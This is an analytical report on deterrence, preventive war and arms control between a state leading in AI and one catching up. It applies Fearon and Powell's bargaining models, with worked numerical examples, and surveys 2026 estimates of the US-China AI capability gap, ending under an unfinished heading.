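# Deterrence and arms control when a lead in AI is temporary

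## What is being deterred, and what makes a lead temporary?

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by making them expect to lose more than they would gain. Most of the modern theory dates from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each kept nuclear forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, which is called a second-strike capability. As long as both sides had it, neither could expect to gain by attacking first.

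Artificial intelligence poses a new problem for deterrence theory. Several American companies say they aim to build AI systems that outperform people at most or all mental work, and some analysts think the first state to have such systems could dominate the others. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop such systems first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite that proposal and President Donald Trump's line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" as evidence that many Americans already believe in a race.

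In this report, the leader is the state that is ahead in AI at a given time, and the follower is the state that is behind and may catch up. Most writers treat the United States as the leader and China as the follower, though the reasoning is much the same with the roles swapped.

### Two acts to deter

The follower may attack before the leader becomes dominant. This would be a preventive attack, which a state makes because it expects to be weaker later, rather than a pre-emptive one, which it makes because it believes its enemy is about to strike. A preventive attack on an AI programme could range from hacking the computers that train new systems to firing missiles at data centres.

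Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would use force to stop a rival's AI project. Officials may dismiss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as science fiction. Cyberattacks may not be enough to stop the project, and it is hard to picture China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and they think a government would be more likely to take that risk again if it could see that the other side's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly.

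Once the leader has an advantage, it may use it to disarm the follower or dictate terms. At the extreme, it could end the follower's existence as an independent country, which Patell and Guest (2026) call "trampling" in *Demonstrating Restraint*. Restraint is the leader's choice not to threaten a rival's survival, even if it becomes able to.

Burdette and Demelash raise both temptations at the start of their 2025 working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, when they ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of advanced AI for themselves or to deny them to a rival. Each act also makes the other more likely, because the follower attacks out of fear of what the leader will do later, and a leader that expects an attack has a reason to hurry.

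### Threats and assurances

Deterring either act takes a threat (if you act, you suffer) and an assurance (if you hold back, you are safe). The economist Thomas Schelling (1966) pointed out in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, that "One more step and I shoot" works only on someone who also believes "And if you stop I won't". Someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. Worse, an enemy who expects to be attacked anyway has more reason to strike first, and to do it sooner.

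To deter a preventive attack by the follower, the leader has to make both a threat and an assurance. The threat to bomb the follower if it bombs the leader's data centres is easy to believe, and a nuclear-armed state hardly needs to state it. The assurance is much harder to believe, because the leader has to promise that a follower who leaves the AI programme alone will still be safe after the programme has succeeded. Some strategists would instead have the follower make the threats and sabotage any rival's bid for dominance, a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

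In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to consider an imaginary confrontation with China, varying how strong China was and whether it had shown restraint in the past. When China was stronger, respondents found its threats more believable and its assurances less believable. A record of restraint made the assurances more believable. Because the respondents were members of the public considering a hypothetical crisis, the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size among heads of government.

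In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly finds that strong states succeed at coercion only about a third of the time, and argues that targets often resist because they fear being punished even if they comply. Libya is an awkward case for states offering assurances. Muammar Gaddafi sought and got American assurances against regime change before dismantling his nuclear programme in the 2000s. The assurances held for some years, but in 2011 the United States intervened against his regime. Cebul and colleagues count the coercion as a success and the intervention as, arguably, a broken promise.

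Waiting does little to make an assurance credible either. Schelling observed that a deterrent assurance normally becomes more credible each day that the other side stays back and nobody shoots. Those days are weaker evidence before an AI lead has arrived. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) explains that a state with hostile aims may behave well while others can still punish it, so its good conduct now is little guide to how it will act once its growing power makes it harder to punish. Its threats about the future are easier to believe, because a state that is getting stronger will be more willing to fight later.

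The follower wants a credible commitment, a promise that others believe its maker will keep when the time comes. Ordinarily, a state that breaks a treaty can expect to lose trade and military partners, which gives others some reason to believe its promises. Delaney argues in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that a state with complete dominance would no longer be constrained by such penalties, so nobody could hold it to what it had signed beforehand. The follower would therefore have less reason to believe the promise just when it starts to matter.

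When the leader is the one being deterred, the follower must make the threat, and its best threat is a second strike. The follower's assurance that it will not attack a leader who holds back should be fairly easy to believe while the follower is weaker, but harder to believe if the leader expects to be overtaken.

### What counts as decisive

A decisive strategic advantage is the ability to get one's way against every rival and to keep that position. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes this from an "overwhelming" advantage, which would let a state win with negligible losses. A state with only a decisive advantage could still suffer significant losses in a confrontation, so it might prefer trade and growth and leave its rivals alone.

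Researchers disagree about whether AI could give any state such a position. The case for it usually starts with intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each advance speeds up the next. A few months could then separate roughly human-level systems from vastly better ones. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the further claim that, past some point, the leader can hold or widen the gap indefinitely.

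Nuclear weapons are the obvious obstacle to exploiting a lead in AI, but Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks a large lead could weaken their deterrent effect. On this view, countries have kept a second-strike capability mainly because finding and stopping every weapon is expensive, and AI that does most of the engineering could make this cheaper for only one side. The other side might be slow to respond. Builders began the first of the US Navy's new Columbia-class missile submarines in 2020 and expect to finish it in 2031. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) cites this schedule as a warning that if AI speeds up science, a rival might find weaknesses in a deterrent faster than anyone can rebuild it.

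The sceptics think this badly underrates the task. A would-be hegemon has to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it can bear, and Patell and Guest note that this would require many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. Delaney points out that a state can keep its nuclear command systems off any network a hacker could reach, and that a partly successful disarming attack might leave dozens of warheads ready for launch. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon argues countermeasures could defeat such attacks even if a superintelligence planned them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued more broadly, in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that nuclear deterrence is a key check on what even a technologically very powerful state can impose on others.

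Delaney puts the chance that the only state with superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage above 50 per cent. A commenter who had looked into the question for a while put it below 10 per cent. Nobody can test either estimate, and much of the disagreement is about nuclear forces. A follower may act on its fears long before anyone settles the question, because even a modest chance of losing its independence is a serious threat.

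Because the definition includes the word "keep", an advantage that ends was never a decisive strategic advantage. Yet Patell and Guest, who define the term as lasting indefinitely, soon afterwards discuss adversaries who expect it to be temporary. It is clearer to say that a leader may for a time have enough of an advantage to threaten a rival's survival. That advantage becomes fully decisive only if the leader can lock it in by using it to secure a gain that outlasts it, such as the permanent disarmament of the follower.

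### The timeline

The three dates that matter are today, the start of the lead, and its end. One state is nearly always slightly ahead in AI, so a lead here starts only when being ahead gives the leader a new power over the follower. The window is the period from then until the advantage ends.

Suppose the leader's advantage will begin in two years and last for three. Today the follower can still do real damage to the leader's programme, and the leader cannot yet overpower anyone, so a preventive attack makes most sense in the first two years. Pimpale makes the same point about sabotage, which is of little use once the leader has trained the systems that matter. From year two to year five, the danger comes mainly from the leader. A promise of restraint made today therefore matters most in those three years, but the follower has to believe it now, while attacking is still an option.

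The real dates will be less clear than that. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects the technology to emerge through many small steps and sooner in some fields than in others, with no single moment at which one state could impose itself on the rest. Delaney agrees that there is no threshold and thinks the size of the lead matters, so reaching superintelligence a week early would not by itself bring supremacy. If they are right, the window may open in cyber operations long before it opens in anything that threatens a nuclear force, if it ever opens there. The follower will have to act on a guess about the dates.

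The simplest way for a lead to end is for the follower to catch up, by training equal systems or stealing the leader's. Rendall and colleagues mention writers who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. As Delaney notes, a follower that is confident it can keep pace has less reason to attack. However, China might steal a model and still lack the computing power to use it to compete.

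The follower can also gain strength in another field. A larger or better-hidden nuclear force might leave it as safe as before, even while it is still behind in AI.

A lead may also stop mattering so much. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes AI progress as a ladder of capability levels. A system high on the ladder could plausibly give a decisive advantage over a rival with today's AI but none over a rival one rung down. If both states keep climbing, the leader may stay ahead for decades and gain little from it. Anyone who judged the window by AI performance alone would miss this ending, just as they would miss the better-hidden missiles.

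### A promise that need not last for ever

A promise of permanent restraint is almost impossible to believe, because governments change and a state that means well today may want more once dominance comes within reach. But Patell and Guest suggest that adversaries might expect a US advantage to be temporary, either because they would catch up in AI or because they would gain strategic advantages outside it. In that case, restraint has to last "only long enough for the strategic situation to change".

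The suggestion is part of a wider argument that adversaries' doubts lower the amount of reassurance needed to keep them from attacking. They may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is on course for one, or that it would want to trample them, and each doubt reduces the reassurance required. An expected end to the lead instead shortens the time for which the reassurance has to work. A five-year promise, unlike a permanent one, fits within the careers of the officials who make it.

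Patell and Guest give the idea one paragraph and return to it only briefly when they discuss escrow, an arrangement in which the United States would hand assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. If the third party returned the assets only a considerable time after the United States had reached a set level of AI, rivals would have a limited period of relative safety in which to negotiate or advance their own AI, which could restore some balance of power. Patell and Guest do not say how long this period would need to be or how a follower would know that the leader's advantage had ended.

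They also briefly discuss the opposite worry in an appendix. If the leader holds back, the follower may build its own powerful AI and erase the advantage. The prospect of losing its lead may therefore make the leader more dangerous, because it has to use its advantage soon or not at all.

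## Why would a state attack over a shift in power that will later reverse?

Rendall and colleagues note that states have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival could gain a decisive advantage. If the leader's advantage is going to end, the follower could instead endure a few bad years and avoid a war. Whether an expected end to the advantage would calm the follower's fears depends on what the leader can do while it lasts, and the standard models of war are a good way to work that out.

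### Fearon's puzzle

War is expensive even for the winner. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) asks why states fight when they could agree beforehand on roughly what the war would have given them. Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each side $20, and each has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each of them (half of $100, less the $20). Any peaceful split that gives each state more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31, is better for both than war.

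The cost of war always leaves room for such a bargain, provided that governments do not prefer to gamble with their survival and can divide what they are fighting over. Some prizes look indivisible, such as a throne or world dominance. But as Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), even then both sides would do better with a lottery that has the same odds as the war, because a lottery destroys nothing. The problem is that the loser could reject the result and fight anyway.

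Fearon identifies two main reasons why rational governments might still fail to reach a bargain that both prefer to war. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that it may want to hide or exaggerate, which makes it hard for them to agree on how a war would turn out. They may also be unable to trust each other to keep the bargain, because no higher authority will enforce it. Fearon attributes preventive war to this second problem, which political scientists call a commitment problem.

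A state that is gaining power would like to promise its rival a permanent fair share, to avoid being attacked while it is still weak. But once it is stronger, it can demand more, and its rival will have to give way. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks to avoid the worse peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion.

Fearon's example is the First World War. German leaders were willing to risk a general war in 1914 partly because they feared Russia's growing army. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans and endangered Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, without attacking either country. Russian leaders might have wanted to promise moderation there, but nobody could have held them to it. Fearon does not think this fear caused the war by itself, since the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

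### Powell's condition

Powell's model shows how large a shift in power has to be before it causes a war. In the AI case, the leader is gaining power. The follower is the declining state, even if it is roughly the leader's equal in war today, because its overall position is about to get worse.

The two states divide a prize worth 1 every year, indefinitely. If they fought now, the leader would win with probability *p*. Next year that probability will rise to *p* + Δ and stay there. A war permanently destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, and the winner takes all of what remains in every later year.

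If the follower attacks now, it wins with probability 1 − *p*, so it can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) a year.

If the follower waits, the leader will soon be able to expect (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*) a year from fighting, and will not settle for less. The follower can therefore keep at most 1 − (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*) a year after the shift. Before the shift, the leader can offer concessions to avoid war, but no more than the whole of that year's prize, which is 1.

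Let δ be the weight that a state puts on next year compared with this year. A prize of 1 in every year is then worth 1/(1 − δ) in total, and the follower prefers to attack if

(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ[1 − (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*)]/(1 − δ).

For a patient state, δ is close to 1, and one year of generous concessions hardly matters beside all the years that follow. The comparison then comes down to the yearly shares:

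(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) > 1 − (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*).

Multiplying out both sides removes *p* and leaves

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

On the left is what the follower gains by fighting now instead of after the shift. On the right is what the war destroys.

Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the prize, so *d* = 0.2 and the threshold for Δ is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If the two states are evenly matched today, the follower can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 a year from attacking. If the leader's chance of winning will rise by 0.2, to 0.7, the leader can later insist on 0.56 a year. The follower can still get up to 0.44, so it does better by waiting. If the leader's chance will rise by 0.4, to 0.9, the leader can insist on 0.72. The follower would then keep 0.28 at most, so it attacks.

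The threshold is generous because it assumes that the follower keeps everything saved by avoiding war. In Fearon's version of the model, the rising state makes the demands, and a very patient rival would attack over almost any lasting loss of strength. In this example, a rise above 0.25 therefore leads to war however the two sides bargain, while a smaller rise allows peace but does not guarantee it.

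### When the shift reverses

In Powell's worked example, power shifts once, permanently. The calculation below, which is not Powell's, extends that example to a temporary lead. Suppose the leader's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.9 when the lead begins and returns to 0.5 when it ends.

In this model, the follower has reason to attack even though it will be as strong as ever in a few years. A war fought at the leader's peak would settle the division of the prize for good, so recovering later would not help a follower that had already lost. Before the window opens, the follower expects 0.40 from attacking and at most 0.28 from waiting.

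The leader faces much the same problem at its peak, because it is now the state about to decline. If it fights then, it can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 a year permanently. If it waits until its lead is gone, the follower will again be able to insist on 0.40, and the leader will keep at most 0.60. Its decline is the same size as the follower's, 0.4, so the same threshold of 0.25 applies to its decision to attack. If the rise and fall were only 0.2, the leader would expect 0.56 from fighting and up to 0.60 from waiting, so it could let its advantage lapse without attacking.

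A lasting peace has to give each state at least what it could win by fighting at its own best moment. Fighting is worth 0.40 to the follower at its best moment, before the window, and 0.72 to the leader at its best moment. Together they would need 1.12 of a prize worth 1, so no such peace is possible. With the smaller shift they would need only 0.96, and a deal is possible. The length of the window does not affect these totals.

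The leader could try to extract concessions while it is ahead instead of fighting. But the follower would take those concessions back once the lead ended, unless they had also removed its ability to recover. A leader that wants to keep its gains therefore has reason to prefer measures such as disarming the follower or replacing its government, which are hard to achieve through threats alone.

*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) finds the same pattern in several models of domestic politics, where a group acts because its strength will not last. In a model of coups by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, an economic crisis gives a rich elite a brief chance to overthrow a government that represents the poor. The government would promise low taxes to prevent a coup. But the elite knows that the government will have no reason to keep this promise once normal times return and the threat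 of a coup disappears, so it seizes power. For much the same reason, rebels in Fearon's model of civil war keep fighting while the government is temporarily weak.

Locking in a temporary advantage need not involve violence. In a model by Rui de Figueiredo, a political party that seldom wins office uses its time in power to protect its policies with rules that are hard for its opponents to undo. It does this even though the rules make its policies less flexible and so less valuable. Powell reports that de Figueiredo found support for this in the timing of such laws in American states.

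### When gains end with the window

A short lead looks much less dangerous if the leader can demand better terms while it is ahead but cannot stop the follower from recovering afterwards. This might be the case if the follower has nuclear forces that the leader cannot find and destroy, since the follower could then put up with bad trade deals for a while without risking its existence.

Suppose the follower cares equally about each of the next 20 years, and the leader's advantage covers the first three. The follower keeps at most 0.28 a year during the window and at most 0.60 a year afterwards, when the two sides are evenly matched again. Its average over the 20 years is about 0.55, comfortably above the 0.40 that it could expect from attacking. (That 0.40 is itself generous, because it assumes that the follower's own victory would last.)

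In general, if the window takes up a fraction *w* of the future that the follower cares about, and the leader cannot lock in its gains, the follower prefers to attack if *w*Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. A rise of 0.4 that lasts for three years out of 20 is therefore equivalent to a permanent rise of 0.06. In this example, the follower would prefer to attack only if the window lasted more than twelve and a half years.

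| Length of the lead | Can the leader lock in its gains? | Follower's yearly average if it waits, at most | If it attacks | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | No need to | 0.28 | 0.40 | Attack |
| 3 years of 20 | Yes | 0.28 | 0.40 | Attack |
| 3 years of 20 | No | 0.55 | 0.40 | Wait |
| 15 years of 20 | No | 0.36 | 0.40 | Attack |

A short window reassures the follower only to the extent that the leader cannot lock in its gains. A real follower will not know whether the leader can. With a three-year window and the same numbers, the follower would attack if it put the chance of lock-in above about 56 per cent. If lock-in left it with nothing, instead of 0.28 a year, the threshold would fall to about 28 per cent. These percentages suggest why a forecast of catching up in three years may do little to reassure a follower that fears for its independence, but they are not estimates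 for the United States and China.

According to Fearon, a rising state can protect itself by giving away some of its new strength. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, great powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals take compensating gains, which reduced the rivals' incentive to attack. For an AI leader, the equivalent might be sharing some computing power or technology, or giving up the means of disarming the follower. In the model, either would help by reducing what the leader could take at its peak. The concession would have to be irreversible, and the leader would have to make it while the follower could still attack.

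The follower could also make itself safer by committing to fight rather than accept worse terms later. Fearon observes that its bargaining power would then not fall, so it would have no need to attack early. A second-strike capability can help make this threat credible when the follower's survival is at stake, but the threat is much harder to believe when the leader is asking for a better trade deal.

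### Slow shifts

Slow but persistent shifts in power can also cause war, so a leader can't count on avoiding an attack by gaining power gradually. Krainin (2015) found this in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, which models shifts over any number of periods, whereas Powell's condition compares one year with the next.

For example, with the earlier numbers, if the leader's chance of winning rose by 0.05 a year for eight years, no single rise would come near 0.25, but the total would be 0.4. A patient follower looking eight years ahead would still expect to end up with 0.28 or less. Gradual progress does give the leader more years to offer concessions, which may satisfy a follower that cares mostly about the near future.

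Krainin also found that a shift may cause war only after some delay, so a follower that has tolerated the first few years of a leader's rise may still attack to prevent the rest of it. If AI advances in small steps, as Mazarr expects, the follower would avoid a sudden shock but would still have a reason to attack.

### Visible and hidden investment

So far this section has treated the shift as something that simply happens, as when one economy grows faster than another. In a 2014 article, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that shifts large and fast enough to threaten war almost always come from a government's decision to build new military capabilities. Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, illustrates the difference with Japan and West Germany, whose economies grew quickly in the 1980s. The United States never treated them as security threats, because neither turned its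 wealth into a powerful military. If Iran decided to build nuclear weapons, its position relative to the United States would change far more, even though its economy has not been catching up.

Military investment takes time to produce results, often many years for nuclear weapons. If a stronger rival can see the programme, it can threaten to strike before the weapons are ready. A government that expects this will not start the programme, so there is no shift in power and no war. Debs and Monteiro conclude that wars over a shift in power require uncertainty about whether a state is arming. A state that wants to change the balance will hide its programme, and its rival may then attack on suspicion, sometimes when there is no programme to destroy.

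The theory's main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, when the Bush administration wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein was pursuing nuclear weapons. The political scientist David Lake objected that practically everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. A reader of Kocher's article pointed to press reports that a CIA official had told the White House in 2002 that Iraq had none. These accounts contradict each other, but under either one the administration would have had less genuine doubt about Iraq's weapons than the theory requires. Iraq still shows that a government can fight a preventive war over a shift in power that was not coming.

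Kocher found the argument reassuring about the United States and China, because China had already acquired nuclear weapons in 1964 and any attempt to build a navy that could project power around the world would be easy to see and take decades. This reassurance applies less well to AI. Other governments can see a large data centre being built, but they cannot easily tell how capable its systems are or whether researchers have found a much better way to train them. The same systems also serve ordinary customers, so a rival cannot infer from their existence alone that a government is seeking military dominance.

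Even a fully visible AI programme might be hard to deter. The argument that a threat of attack can deter a programme is strongest when a strong state can strike a weaker one with acceptable losses, as the United States could in Iraq. A state trailing in AI that threatened to bomb American data centres would be threatening a nuclear power, and American companies would have commercial reasons to keep building them despite the threat.

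Uncertainty can also make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states know how power will shift. In its model, they estimate the shift from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than in the standard models, and a sudden window of opportunity is less dangerous. With Powell's numbers, for example, if the follower thinks the leader's probability of winning is equally likely to rise by 0.4 or stay the same, the expected rise is 0.2, which is below the threshold.

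These results are compatible because they concern different unknowns. A follower that is unsure whether a lead in AI will ever become decisive should be more willing to wait, as Patell and Guest argue. But if it suspects that the leader is hiding a breakthrough, it may conclude that it has less time than it thought.

### What the models leave out

The simple version of Powell's condition assumes that a war destroys the same share of the prize, *d*, whether it is fought today or at the leader's peak. If a war always destroyed half the prize, the threshold would be 1, and no rise in the chance of winning could exceed it. This roughly explains why nuclear powers have been able to tolerate large changes in each other's strength. But some analysts fear AI because it might let the leader disarm a nuclear rival with little destruction.

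Suppose that war now would destroy 60 per cent of the prize, while war at the leader's peak would destroy only 5 per cent and the leader would win it with probability 0.9. An evenly matched follower could expect 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 a year from attacking now. By waiting, it would keep at most 1 − (0.9 × 0.95), or about 0.15. It would therefore attack now if the leader could make a victory at its peak permanent. If war now would destroy 80 per cent of the prize, the follower would expect only 0.10 from attacking and would wait. AI's effect on how destructive war is may therefore matter as much as its effect on the odds of winning.

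The size of the prize is also fixed in these calculations. If AI doubled the prize, 0.28 of the new one would be worth more than 0.40 of the old one, at least if the follower cared about its own prosperity and not only its position relative to the leader. A follower that expected to share in the growth would have more reason to wait, provided it believed the leader would let it keep its share.

States also have options short of all-out war. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) adds trade barriers to the standard model and compares them with "hassling", meaning limited conflict that affects how power shifts. Trade barriers in this model do not change the shift in power, but they make both economies poorer, which reduces what there is to fight over and may make the declining state less inclined to attack. Sabotage of an AI programme would be closer to hassling, and a follower that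 could delay the leader this way might not need a war.

Most of these models assume that keeping the peace costs nothing. Powell describes a second route to war, in which a state can deter its rival but would rather fight once than pay for deterrence forever. In 1953, a few years after the Soviet Union had ended the American nuclear monopoly, President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that if the cost of deterrence continued indefinitely, it might drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship. A state that is behind in AI but expects to catch up faces heavy spending for only a few years, which should make it more patient. The leader may expect to pay for much longer, since it will still have to deter its rival after losing its lead.

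The basic models also leave out domestic politics. Powell shows that a government may choose a war that is bad for the country if winning would help it stay in power. In his 1992 article *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, Randall Schweller argued that declining authoritarian states had preferred preventive war and that no democracy had ever started one. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a serious problem for the claim about democracies if Kocher is right to call it a preventive war. Schweller's broader observation that shifts in power have only sometimes led to war has held up better.

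Military plans may explain some of the difference. Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, examined twelve shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945 and argued that war is likely when the declining state has a manoeuvre strategy, which aims to win quickly by outflanking and disrupting the enemy, and unlikely when it has only an attrition strategy, which aims to wear the enemy down. Twelve cases are too few to settle the matter, and none involved two nuclear powers. If Lee's argument applies to AI, a follower with a plausible plan to attack an AI programme quickly and with few losses would be more dangerous than one that could expect only a long war.

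There is also some statistical evidence that governments act on fears about the future. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) estimates each state's chance of winning a future war, instead of relying only on its strength at the time. When a state's expected chance of winning rose, another state was more likely to start a war against it. This evidence does not show how governments would act if they also expected the shift to reverse.

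## How long do leads in AI last, and could one become permanent?

The three-year window in the examples above was only an illustration. On most measures from the second half of 2026, the best Chinese AI models are three to seven months behind the best American ones. That is the catch-up time, or how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present level, which is different from the window. A six-month gap can last for years because American companies build better models while Chinese companies are matching the current ones.

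### Measuring the gap

The usual way to measure a lead is to take a new model from the follower, find the leader's first model that scored as well on the same tests, and count the months between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* does this by comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. It uses scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. By this count, DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, was almost ten months behind, while the leading open-weight models of mid-2026 were two to three and a half months behind. The best open-weight models are now Chinese and the best closed ones American, so this gap is a reasonable stand-in for the one between the two countries.

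Sebastian Raschka also used Artificial Analysis scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, about three months behind the best closed models available to the public.

On a separate index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was further behind. A commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that it came out on 23 October with a score that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had first exceeded on 23 April. The same model is three months behind on one index and six on another, largely because the indexes combine different tests.

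Followers also tend to look better on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. A likely reason is that developers train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public questions.

Cyber tests come closer to measuring what would worry a rival's military. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two recent Chinese models performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. In October 2026 Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months.

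Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, measures the gap between American and Chinese AI as a percentage. The gap was 15 per cent early in 2026 and 9 per cent in May, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). It fell to 6 per cent in June, as *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported, and to 3 per cent after DeepSeek released a new model in September. The last figure comes from scores on LiveBench, a public set of questions and tasks. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and the best model from the American company Anthropic scored 83.4, according to 金融界's *彭博：DeepSeek新模型发力，中美顶尖AI跑分差距缩至3%* (2026).

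Converting a 3 per cent lead into months requires knowing how fast the top scores are rising. Results also bunch near the top of a test, so two models that differ a good deal on harder work may get similar scores. Estimates of the lead vary as much in percentages as they do in months. China Daily also cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the American lead at 2.7 per cent in March, two months before Bloomberg put it at 9 per cent.

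| Who measured it | When (2026) | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December | General tests, best open-weight model | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Since January | General tests, average | 4 months |
| AISI | July | Cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Cyber tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | October | LiveBench scores | 3 per cent |

One strong release can upset all of these estimates. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Moonshot released Kimi K3. It beat the best American models at designing the visible parts of websites, and Axios headlined its story *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The headline was premature,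 because skill at web design is a poor guide to skill at hacking. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought Kimi K3 had cut the overall gap from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. By October, the former US national security adviser Jake Sullivan put the lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

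Catch-up time looks shortest on the day the follower releases a model, and then it grows until the next release. Suppose a Chinese company's new model matches an American one that is four months old. Just before the company's next release, its best model will match an American one that is ten months old if the release takes six months, or sixteen months old if it takes a year. Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases, and The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company expects this to become a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. Releases by other Chinese companies would fill some of the gaps.

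Comparisons of public models also miss the models that companies have built but not released, which a state that fears domination has to worry about too. OpenAI, for example, cancelled a planned release in September 2026 over safety concerns. If American companies use their best models internally for four months before release, and Chinese companies for one, the true gap is three months longer than the public one. The real delays are secret, but American companies have more to lose from exposing their best models to imitators, so their true lead is probably larger than it looks.

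In late November, several outlets reported that the gap might widen to nine months, a figure from The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* (2026). According to a summary in Parekh's *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026), researchers at DeepSeek estimated in October that the gap would grow to nine months, from about three to six, if American companies completely stopped others from training on their models' outputs. The estimate came before new American limits on computing power in November, which could widen the gap further.

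### How followers catch up

The follower's main advantage is that somebody else has already found out what works. It can skip the failed experiments behind a published method, and even when the method is secret, the finished product shows that the result is possible. Lambert attributes Kimi K3 to good execution in known areas such as data, algorithms and model design, rather than to a new discovery.

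Methods also become more efficient, so it costs less each year to reach a given level. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the computing power required falls about sixfold a year. If the leader has *R* times as much computing power as the follower, and the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, then the follower can afford to match the leader's present model after

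log *R* / log *g* years.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one overall, and at about 3.5 to one between a leading American company and a Chinese counterpart. With *g* at 6, these ratios give catch-up times of about 15 and eight months, both longer than most of the measured gaps. The measured gaps may be shorter because American companies put a smaller share of their computing power into training, and the follower may also be getting help from the leader.

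Some of that help comes through distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, carried in Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. Analysts in Osmonbekov's *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap* (2026) said that distillation only partly explained Chinese progress, because the companies had also become more efficient.

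Distillation works only on models that outsiders can use. It can bring a follower close to the leader's public models, but it reveals little about a stronger model that the leader keeps private.

A lead can also be lost to theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model itself, even if its developer has not released it. Parrack argues that an American lead is an illusion if China can take most of it overnight, and says that leading AI companies are not on course to secure themselves against attacks by a state. But a thief still needs enough computing power to make use of the model. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, China starts about six months behind and cuts the gap to two by stealing a model, but a shortage of computing power then slows it down.

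Researchers also carry knowledge across borders. China can gain from those who return from American companies, but many of the strongest leave China for American companies. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), says American companies attract Chinese researchers with higher pay, more computing power and talented colleagues. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months.

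### What slows them down

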